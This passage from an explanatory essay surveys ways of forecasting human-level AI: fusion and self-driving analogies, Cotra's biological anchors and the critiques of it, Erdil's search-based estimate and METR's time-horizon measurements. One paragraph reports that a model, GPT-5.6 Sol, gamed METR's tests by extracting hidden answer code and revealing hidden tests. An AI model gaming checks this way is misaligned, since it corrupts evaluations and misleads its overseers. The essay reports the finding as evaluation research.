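| 2039 (projected) | ITER | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 14 years |

Between 1969 and 1995 the record doubled about 15 times, or once every 1.7 years. In March 1985 the Princeton physicist Harold Furth predicted in *Reaching Ignition in the Tokamak* that tokamaks could continue a 20-year trend and reach all the conditions for ignition, when the fuel keeps itself hot, by the mid-1990s. His forecast was more cautious than a simple extrapolation. The record was then 5.4 doublings short of what a power plant needs, so at 1.2 years per doubling tokamaks would have reached that level by about 1991.

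Instead, progress slowed and then stopped. By 2025 no tokamak had beaten the TFTR record of 1995, which was still 2.7 doublings short. *Fifty years in fusion and the way forward* (Jacquinot, 2009) credits a higher record to the Japanese tokamak JT-60U, but that record also dates from the 1990s.

Wan and Xu (2023), in *Steady-state burning plasma*, attribute the stall to a lack of larger machines. A bigger tokamak holds its heat for longer, and doubling the radius might quadruple that time, according to IFP's history of the field, *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024). Bigger machines also cost more. American spending on fusion rose from $24 million in 1967 to $316 million in 1977, while ITER, the international successor to the machines of the 1980s, will cost more than $25 billion. The trend therefore depended on budgets as well as physics, so Furth's forecast could be wrong about the pace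 even though he knew the endpoint. SPARC, a smaller private tokamak with stronger magnets, could reach power-plant conditions before ITER, but Wurzel and Hsu list it for 2027, more than thirty years after Furth's date.

Reaching the required triple product doesn't guarantee a power plant. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses its fuel with lasers, released 1.5 times as much fusion energy as the lasers delivered. By April 2025 that ratio had exceeded four. But Wurzel points out that in laser fusion, far less than 1% of the energy used to run the lasers ends up in the fuel. The triple product doesn't include that loss.

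### Self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars had measures of progress but no agreed endpoint. In 2007 several cars completed the Urban Challenge, a race that the American defence research agency DARPA held in a mock town. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to ride in a self-driving car within five years. In California, the drivers supervising Google's test cars had to take over about once every 1,250 miles in 2015 and once every 5,000 miles in 2016. The distance between takeovers had doubled twice in a year, but nobody knew how many more doublings the cars would need.

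Some of the requirements for self-driving cars became clear only on real streets. Second Thoughts reports that once companies ran cars without drivers, people disabled them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, some cars blundered into fire scenes, and one drove into wet concrete. Engineers could encounter these problems only after solving more basic ones, because a car that can't stay in its lane doesn't drive far enough to reach a fire scene. The 2023 post described the cars as still "not ready for prime time" after millions of driverless miles.

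Whether the early promises failed depends on what counts as a self-driving car. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline. By early 2026 it was giving several hundred thousand paid rides a week, but only within set areas of a few American cities. Elon Musk was much further off. He said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but the company didn't start a taxi service until 2025, with a few cars in Austin and an employee in each. All of these services are easier to achieve than a car that can drive itself wherever a person can, and forecasters in 2012 had little idea how large that difference was.

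### Flight and the nuclear chain reaction

Experts have also thought a technology was far away when it was close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction in uranium at about 10%, and in December 1942 he ran the first one.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used both stories in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that an important technology can seem decades away even to the people who are about to build it. If so, AI researchers' feeling that human-level AI is remote is weak evidence of when it will arrive.

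Wright and Fermi each lacked information that soon became available, and neither was extrapolating a trend. Wright spoke after a season of glider tests in which the wings had produced much less lift than the published tables implied. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and began testing wing shapes themselves. Fermi made his estimate before physicists had measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases. A chain reaction requires each split to cause at least one more on average. In 1941 Fermi's team measured an average of 0.87 in a test pile of uranium and graphite, so they knew how far they had to go, and they reached one in little more than a year.

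The work was secret by then, so outsiders knew none of this. Yudkowsky concludes that only people who see a leading project's results and understand its best ideas have any chance of forecasting the date. This conclusion also counts against outsiders who expect AI soon. Yudkowsky accepts that people also say "fifty years" when a technology really is that far off, so the remark isn't a sign that success is near. Fermi's 10% is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it looks, since events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

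### The problem of choosing cases

Forecasters can cite Wright and Fermi to argue that human-level AI will come soon, or fusion to argue that it will take a long time. People remember these cases because the forecasts were so wrong, so these cases are a poor guide to how often forecasts fail.

Comparisons with earlier nuclear technologies misled fusion researchers. Going from the discovery of fission, the splitting of atoms, to a running reactor had taken four years, and developing the hydrogen bomb had taken less than three. According to IFP, this history encouraged early hopes for fusion power. Lyman Spitzer, who started the Princeton programme in 1951, planned to find out within four years whether controlled fusion was possible and, if so, to have effectively a prototype reactor running within a decade. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion energy within twenty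 years. Three years later Edward Teller, a developer of the hydrogen bomb, was much more cautious. Jacquinot reports that Teller compared the state of fusion to that of flying a hundred years earlier and thought that fusion power might not be economic before the end of the century.

The statistical studies cover many more cases, but they also leave some out. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on cost and production, which excludes any technology that hasn't yet arrived. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that were clearly improving. Both choices make sense for studying the pace of progress, but a forecaster doesn't know which technologies will qualify.

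A fairer test would use predictions published before the outcome was known. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines forecasts from MIT's magazine *Technology Review* and judges them poor. It suggests that the magazine relied too much on scientific advances and might have done better by looking for components, such as lasers and computer chips, that had been improving rapidly for decades. This gives some support for using trends to predict which technologies will matter, but not when they will arrive. AI forecasting has no comparable record yet, since Sarma and colleagues found too few resolved forecasts to show how reliable its methods are.

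Hand-picked cases can still disprove a general rule, although they can't show how often it fails. Furth's forecast shows that even with a long trend and a known endpoint, the predicted date can be wrong. Fermi's estimate shows that a development can come soon after an expert doubts it.

### Which case AI resembles

If people's scores on a narrow test are known and AI systems' scores are rising steadily, a forecaster can estimate when AI will match people, as Kurzweil did for chess. However, no rating scale exists for HLMI, which covers every task.

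The self-driving car is probably the closest broad parallel to human-level AI. Driving and paid work both involve many situations that nobody has fully listed, and developers discover some of them only after deployment. Naam found that AI time horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks, which resembles the gap engineers found between self-driving cars' performance on test tracks and on city streets. If the resemblance holds, AI will do some jobs in some settings long before it can do all of them, and extrapolating from its test scores will make the last jobs seem closer than they are.

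There are two reasons to expect AI to do better than this comparison suggests. A self-driving car has to handle very rare events because a single mistake can kill someone, whereas in many jobs a colleague can correct an error. General-purpose models have also gained abilities their developers didn't plan, so developers may not need to discover each requirement separately. In 2023 Second Thoughts observed that AI's successes were all tasks a qualified person could do in a few minutes without revision, and doubted that larger models of the same kind would lead to anything like AGI. Three years later, the newest models could complete tasks that take a person about a week. That doesn't settle whether they will reach AGI, but developers overcame this obstacle much faster than the history of self-driving cars would suggest.

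Flight and the chain reaction would be better comparisons if human-level AI lacked only one or two ideas or measurements. The wait could then be short, and existing trends would give little warning. But nobody has shown that so little is missing, and the same argument about fusion would have sounded reasonable to Spitzer in 1951.

Fusion is the most useful comparison for the pace of AI progress. Tokamaks improved quickly while governments paid for larger ones, and AI models have improved while companies paid for more computing power. If that spending stops growing, AI progress could slow too, so a forecaster who extends the trend is also predicting that spending will keep growing.

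## Trends in computing power compared with the human brain

Some forecasters use the human brain to supply the endpoint that trend extrapolation lacks. The brain already does the work that human-level AI would have to do, so the amount of computation it uses must be enough for at least one design. If forecasters can estimate that amount, and computing keeps getting cheaper at a known rate, they can calculate when that much computation will become affordable.

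Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition. There are two ways to compare a brain with a computer, and they give very different answers. One compares how many operations each performs in a second of thinking. The other compares the brain's total over a long period of learning with an AI model's training compute, the total number of operations used to train it.

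### The first estimates

Early forecasters compared the speed of computers with that of the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how much computation the retina does, scaled it up to the whole brain and got 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed in about 2010, and strong AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, as Yudkowsky (2021) notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, but strong AI did not arrive with them.

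Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of this kind in 1999. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second and used Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. His estimate was a thousand times Moravec's, a difference equal to 20 years of growth if computing power doubles every two years.

Moravec's failed forecast showed that finding the program for a mind is a bigger problem than the uncertainty about the brain. Even a computer fast enough to run a mind cannot do so without that program. In deep learning, developers find the program by training a network, which takes far more computation than running the finished model for a second. Later forecasters therefore tried to estimate how much computation training would take.

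### Cotra's biological anchors

The most influential attempt is Ajeya Cotra's draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report therefore forecasts transformative AI, but it uses the human brain to estimate the computing power required.

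Cotra first estimated how much training compute such a model would need with the methods of 2020. She assumed that it would perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP in the time it took to process one second's worth of human experience. That is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for cruder designs. A neural network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The cost of training it is then

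training compute = FLOP per second of experience × horizon length × number of horizons

The horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model learning to write grammatical English gets useful feedback on every word, but one learning an ability that only pays off after years, like many that evolution shaped, might need years of experience for each piece of feedback. Cotra thought any value from one second to several years was plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Horizon length differs from METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task takes a person.

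The middle of Cotra's medium range is a horizon of about 30,000 seconds, or eight hours. Her central estimate for that range, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, implies that the model would need about 10¹⁴ eight-hour stretches of experience.

Cotra combined three versions of this calculation with three other "biological anchors", her name for biology-based estimates of the required compute. The figures below come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

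| Anchor | What it assumes | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback takes from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback takes from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
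| Long horizon | Feedback takes from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are much too low | | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 13 powers of ten, although both are based on how nature "trained" a human brain. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that, on average, each did as much computation as a nematode worm.

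Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight because it looked like too little computation. A brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra's central estimate is much higher, partly because engineers' products are usually less efficient than nature's. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and was plainly not transformative, so the unadjusted figure was too low, at least for the algorithms of the time.

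The second half of the model asks when developers could afford these amounts. Cotra extended three trends:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by a factor of about a million.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Cotra based this ceiling on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

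Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimated about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The median was 2040 with inputs she considered aggressive and 2090 with inputs she considered conservative. When she released the draft, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

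One commenter there argued that people should keep the framework even if they rejected the numbers. For example, someone who thinks a lack of data will limit AI more than a lack of computing power can raise the requirement and use a trend for data instead. This flexibility helps people find where they disagree, but it also means that the framework alone doesn't imply any particular date.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

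Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to forecast human-level AI by comparing computers with brains. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people take the computing comparison more seriously only because they know less about how either would use computation.

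In his account, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they have no graph of the knowledge and don't know how the requirement changes as knowledge grows.

Yudkowsky also expected estimates like Cotra's, which are based on today's methods, usually to be too high. Researchers rarely lose knowledge, so the computing power needed to build AI with the best known methods should keep falling. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms would halve the requirement at a steady rate, but he doubted that a steady halving could describe the progress. At her rate, algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006. Someone using the techniques of 2006 should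 then have been able to match any AI of 2021 with 50 times as much computing power, but researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had already answered similar complaints and gave Yudkowsky much the same answer. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He argued that training one gigantic model with the methods of 2020 is a crude way to build AI, but if it would work, AI should arrive by the time somebody can afford it, because developers will either take that route or find a cheaper one. A new idea would make AI arrive sooner, so the estimate would still hold as a latest date.

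This is a good answer to the point about 20 watts, because Cotra described a procedure that might produce a mind and estimated its price, whereas nobody knows how to turn 20 watts into one. But the limit holds only if the procedure works, and Yudkowsky suspected it would not. He expected GPT-3's design, enlarged to the size of a brain, to stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but developers also changed how they train them, so his claim about the unaltered design remains untested.

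The reply also makes the report less informative than it seemed, because a latest date is compatible with any earlier one, including the much earlier dates that Yudkowsky thought likely. Cotra said that the model probably overestimated the chance of AI in the short term, when obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and underestimated it in the long term, when researchers would probably have found other routes. She still presented 2050 as her median rather than as the latest date.

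### An upper limit without the brain

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI looked for an upper limit that doesn't depend on biology. Their method, *The Direct Approach* (2023), starts from scaling laws, the formulas that researchers fit to how a language model's prediction errors fall as its training compute rises. The errors fall towards a floor above zero, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every word a person will write. The gap between the model's errors and that floor determines how much text an ideal judge would have to read to tell the model's writing from a person's:

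words needed = natural logarithm of the odds the judge wants ÷ gap per word

If the gap is 0.01 per word, a judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 has to read about 460 words. Halving the gap doubles the length to 920.

If a model could write whole scientific papers that no judge could distinguish from an expert's, it could presumably replace the expert in writing them. So the forecaster chooses a length of text, uses the scaling law to find the training compute a model would need to write indistinguishably at that length, and extends the trend in training compute to get a date. This gives an upper limit because a machine can do a job well without imitating a person perfectly, just as a chess computer can beat a human champion without playing like one.

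Most of the uncertainty about the endpoint now comes from the choice of length, which can matter a great deal. Suppose that ten times the training compute shrinks the gap by 30%. Passing at ten times the length would then take about 6.5 more powers of ten of compute, half the distance between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. The scaling law would also have to hold far beyond the models that researchers fitted it to. And because the gap is an average over all words, a model with a very small gap could still fail at the few words in a proof or a plan that everything else depends on.

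### Errors in the inputs

By 2022, Cotra had moved her median from 2050 to 2040. In 2025, John Crox checked the inputs to a 2023 model by Davidson against recent data from Epoch AI. Davidson's model extends Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a retrospective from February 2026, also applies most of Crox's findings to Cotra's model.

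The comparison uses effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient methods. Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but they left out longer training runs, which also raised training compute. Their largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to grow about 30% a year but which tripled each year. Training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they had expected.

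Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and relied mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on the broad abilities of a transformative model. Later research found that the AlexNet measure instead understated progress, because efficiency improves much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple gains, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

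The table uses a simplified calculation to show how much the pace of growth matters. It starts from GPT-3, which used about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and gives the year in which effective compute would reach the central estimate for each of five anchors. The slowest pace, 2.5-fold a year, combines the three trends that Cotra assumed for the years after 2025.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lifetime | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon | Evolution |
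|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2033 | 2043 | 2049 | 2056 | 2066 |
| 3.6-fold | 2029 | 2036 | 2041 | 2045 | 2052 |
| 10.7-fold | 2025 | 2029 | 2031 | 2034 | 2037 |

Cotra's full model assumed faster growth before 2025 and ceilings on the trends afterwards. These assumptions partly cancel out, so the slowest pace gives a date for the medium anchor close to her median. At the measured pace, the same anchor falls in 2031. When growth is fast, the lifetime and evolution anchors are 12 years apart instead of 33, so the choice of anchor matters much less. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, although critics had focused on how strange the anchors are.

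When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its estimate moved to 2030. Sarma and colleagues also report central estimates of around 2030 for compute models with updated trends. This doesn't show that the models are now right, because the new measurements corrected the pace, which people can check every year, but left the endpoint unchanged. Astral Codex Ten counts the new date's match with current opinion in the method's favour, but current opinion could be wrong for the same reasons.

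The original forecast was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as 2030. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, attributed this to its single values for the most important trends. If Cotra had used a range for algorithmic progress, as she did for the required compute, the forecast would have given the early dates more probability.

### Current trends

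Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress still differ, mostly because people measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, compares three estimates for language models, in which the compute needed to train a model to a given performance halves every six to eight months. At that rate, training becomes about three to four times as efficient each year, which is close to the figure Crox used.

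*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a much higher estimate. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, including gains from the later stages of training. But developers catching up can build on what the leaders have already worked out, while a forecast of human-level AI depends on how fast the leaders reach abilities that no model has. Using the catch-up rate in Cotra's model would probably make the forecast date too early.

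The supply of chips was still growing quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of that year. Companies also use these chips to run experiments and finished models, so training runs don't necessarily grow as fast as shipments.

The fastest row of the table assumes that this growth continues. For effective compute to grow 10.7-fold a year until 2031, training compute would have to reach more than a million times its 2020 level, and algorithms would have to keep improving at the same rate. As with tokamaks, much of the progress depends on funding for larger machines. Cotra tried to account for this by putting a ceiling on spending. A model that replaces her growth rates with the measured ones but has no such ceiling leaves out the most obvious reason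 for a slowdown.

### Erdil's estimate from the search for an algorithm

Erdil's 2025 essay also starts from the brain, but treats the search for a good enough learning algorithm as the main uncertainty. Erdil would extrapolate trends only for tasks that AI can already do a little, and would estimate from first principles how much computation, data and searching the other tasks require.

His evidence is a series of forecasts that treated the AI of the day as a guide to later AI. In an influential 2013 economics paper about which jobs computers might take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could specify in rules. Shortly afterwards, deep learning made such rules unnecessary for many tasks. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a machine for cheap prediction, which fitted the systems of the time but not later ones that write text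 and make images.

Erdil's most recent example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that existing language models might affect 20% of work, measured by wages, and that automating 23% of that work would be worth the cost. That leaves 4.6% of all work, on which he expected costs to fall by about 15%. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable forecast for somewhat better versions of existing models, but not for AI ten years later.

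For those later systems, Erdil estimates that the brain uses the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second to run and 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers could already supply both in March 2025, so the main thing missing was the algorithm. To bound the computation needed to find it, Erdil uses evolution, which produced the brain's algorithm with at most about 10⁴⁵ FLOP of useful computation. This limit is higher than Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP because it comes from thermodynamics, while Cotra's comes from an estimate of the computation that nervous systems actually performed.

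Erdil spreads the required search log-uniformly, so that every power of ten between what developers had already used and 10⁴⁵ is equally likely to contain the answer. That gives

chance of success = powers of ten gained ÷ powers of ten in the range

Developers had used a total of between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, and Erdil expected that total to grow a thousandfold, or three powers of ten, by the end of the decade. If the total was 10³⁰, the chance is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%. Erdil halved this to allow for errors in the model and concluded that the chance of human-level AI by 2030 is 10%. If the total was 10²⁶, the chance is 3 ÷ 19, or 16%, which halves to 8%.

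The next table varies both ends of the range, keeping the thousandfold rise and leaving out the final halving.

| Upper limit on the search (FLOP) | 10²⁶ already used | 10³⁰ already used |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁵ | 33% | 60% |
| 10⁴¹ (Cotra's evolution anchor) | 20% | 27% |
| 10⁴⁵ (Erdil's limit) | 16% | 20% |
| 10⁵⁰ | 13% | 15% |

Raising the limit to 100,000 times Erdil's barely changes the chance. Lowering it has a larger effect and may be justified, because researchers can reason about which algorithms to try and evolution could not. If that made their search ten billion times as efficient, the limit would fall to 10³⁵ and the chance could triple. The chance also depends on how fast computing power grows. Computing power that grows 3.6-fold a year takes about five and a half years to rise a thousandfold. If it only doubled each year, it would gain about 1.6 powers of ten in that time, and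 the chance would drop from 20% to 11%.

There is also an argument that 10⁴⁵ is too low. Evolution produced intelligence on Earth, but people could only ask the question on a planet where it did. If most planets with as much life never produce intelligence, repeating the search would usually take longer than it did here.

With a hard upper limit, each failure raises the chance that the next attempt succeeds, because less distance remains before the point by which success must come. Under Laplace's rule, each failure lowers that chance. If developers gain three powers of ten in computing power by 2030 without success, 12 remain, and the chance of success within the next three rises from 20% to 25%. The prediction of eventual success comes entirely from the limit, so someone who doubts the limit has no reason to accept the rising odds.

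The final halving probably makes the estimate too low, because it treats the chance of human-level AI as zero if the model is wrong. Developers might still succeed in a way the model leaves out. For example, Erdil expects developers to build the first human-level AI with a worse algorithm, and to make up for it by spending more on training and running the AI. Erdil therefore thinks the chance should be significantly higher than 10%, but doesn't say by how much.

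Yudkowsky's objection also applies here. Evolution searched by producing animals and keeping the traits of those that reproduced. AI companies spend most of their computing power on training and running models, and only some of it helps anyone find a better algorithm. If total computing power doesn't measure progress in the search, developers could increase it a thousandfold and be hardly any closer to the algorithm, or they could find it through an idea that took almost no computing power.

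The same reasoning gives an order in which AI should match human abilities, which is easier to check than a date. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement but very little time to refine scientific reasoning, so Erdil expects AI to match people at science before it matches them at perceiving and handling physical objects. This reverses a common assumption that scientific work will resist automation. METR's measurements fit Erdil's order so far, with much longer time horizons in mathematics and software than in using a computer by sight or making coffee. Predicting a date would also require knowing the endpoint of the trend.

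## Trends in what AI systems can do in tests

A trend in test results should track human-level AI more closely than a trend in chips or spending, because tests measure what a system can do rather than what goes into it. But most tests give only a short trend, because each can distinguish between systems only within a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on it, although the second was much more capable. On an easy test, two strong recent models would both get nearly full marks. Most AI tests reach saturation within years or even months, meaning that they can no longer distinguish the best systems.

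METR gets a longer trend by measuring how long tasks take people, which has no upper limit. Epoch AI gets one by combining many tests into a single scale.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The test suite that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. According to METR, 66 are very short software tasks, 157 are mostly longer problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five are AI research problems. In one task described by the newsletter Understanding AI, programmers take about eight hours to rewrite part of a trading program to run on graphics chips without changing what it does. Every task comes with full instructions and a program that grades the result as pass or fail.

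To measure how long a task takes people, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no valid measured time, usually because too few people succeeded. Measured times are much less common for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which announced the January suite, gives them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

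The AI model then attempts each task several times, with tools for writing and running code. METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half, so h is its 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

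The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, reported 80% horizons about a fifth as long as the 50% ones, a ratio that corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours, a 90% horizon of 75 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

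A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

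### The doubling times

GPT-2, released in 2019, could complete tasks that take a person about two seconds. By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The table shows how estimates of how fast horizons are growing have changed since then. The January 2026 figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, and its estimates for models released since 2024 have no published interval.

| Suite | Models released | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
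|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019–2025 | 196 days (about 6.5 months) | 162–223 days |
| March 2025 | since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 days |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days |
| March 2025 | since 2024 | 109 days | |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | |
| November 2026 | recent | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | |

Part of the speed-up in January came from the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. On the new suite, one version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214, so the line between them became steeper although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The difference between January's 2.9 months and November's 3.6 may have a similar cause, so it isn't good evidence of a slowdown.

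These revisions affect forecast dates. In spring 2026, Understanding AI assumed that the length of tasks models can complete would double every six or seven months, and expected models to complete week-long tasks some time in 2027. Faisal reported that the newest models could complete tasks of about a working week by November 2026.

By then the January suite had too few hard tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and none of its tasks took longer than 30 hours. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. With so few failures, the estimate of the 50% point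 depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve.

In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it included code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests. This cheating made the model's time horizon harder to measure, because the result depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts.

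Kinniment and colleagues released the next version on 20 November 2026, with tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Their doubling time was 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that the pace would fall in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Developers had been increasing the computing power for this training very quickly from a low base, but once it made up a sizeable share of their spending, it could no longer grow faster than the total. The November figure shows no clear sign of a slowdown yet.

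### Errors in the horizon

The human times are very noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are so likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are. Correcting for this might lower their horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. METR also discards the attempts in which people failed, which causes an error in the other direction. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

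Because of how the curve is fitted, a model's horizon can fall when its results improve. METR tried changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, and a gentler slope crosses the 50% line later. A handful of tasks can also change the estimate substantially. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online, the same model's horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because this removed the five AI research problems, on which it had done very well.

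Errors of this size matter less for the pace of progress. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. Even the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler thought possible is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the current pace. An error that affects only the newest models would change the slope slightly. If their horizons are 30% too high and those of two years earlier are correct, the doubling time would be 3.8 months instead of 3.6. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. That could distort the trend more, and outsiders can't check it without more of METR's data.

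In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question a basic assumption of METR's curve, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They dropped this assumption, refitted the results of 26 models and got better predictions on tasks they had held back. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

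Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the published horizons have grown exponentially, but they worry about forecasting from them because nobody knows how difficulty rises with task length beyond about 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again, the horizon could jump from a week to a year after a small gain in ability. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall while the models kept improving.

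### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index doesn't use human times. Ho and colleagues give each AI model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and assume that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one unit below it scores 27%.

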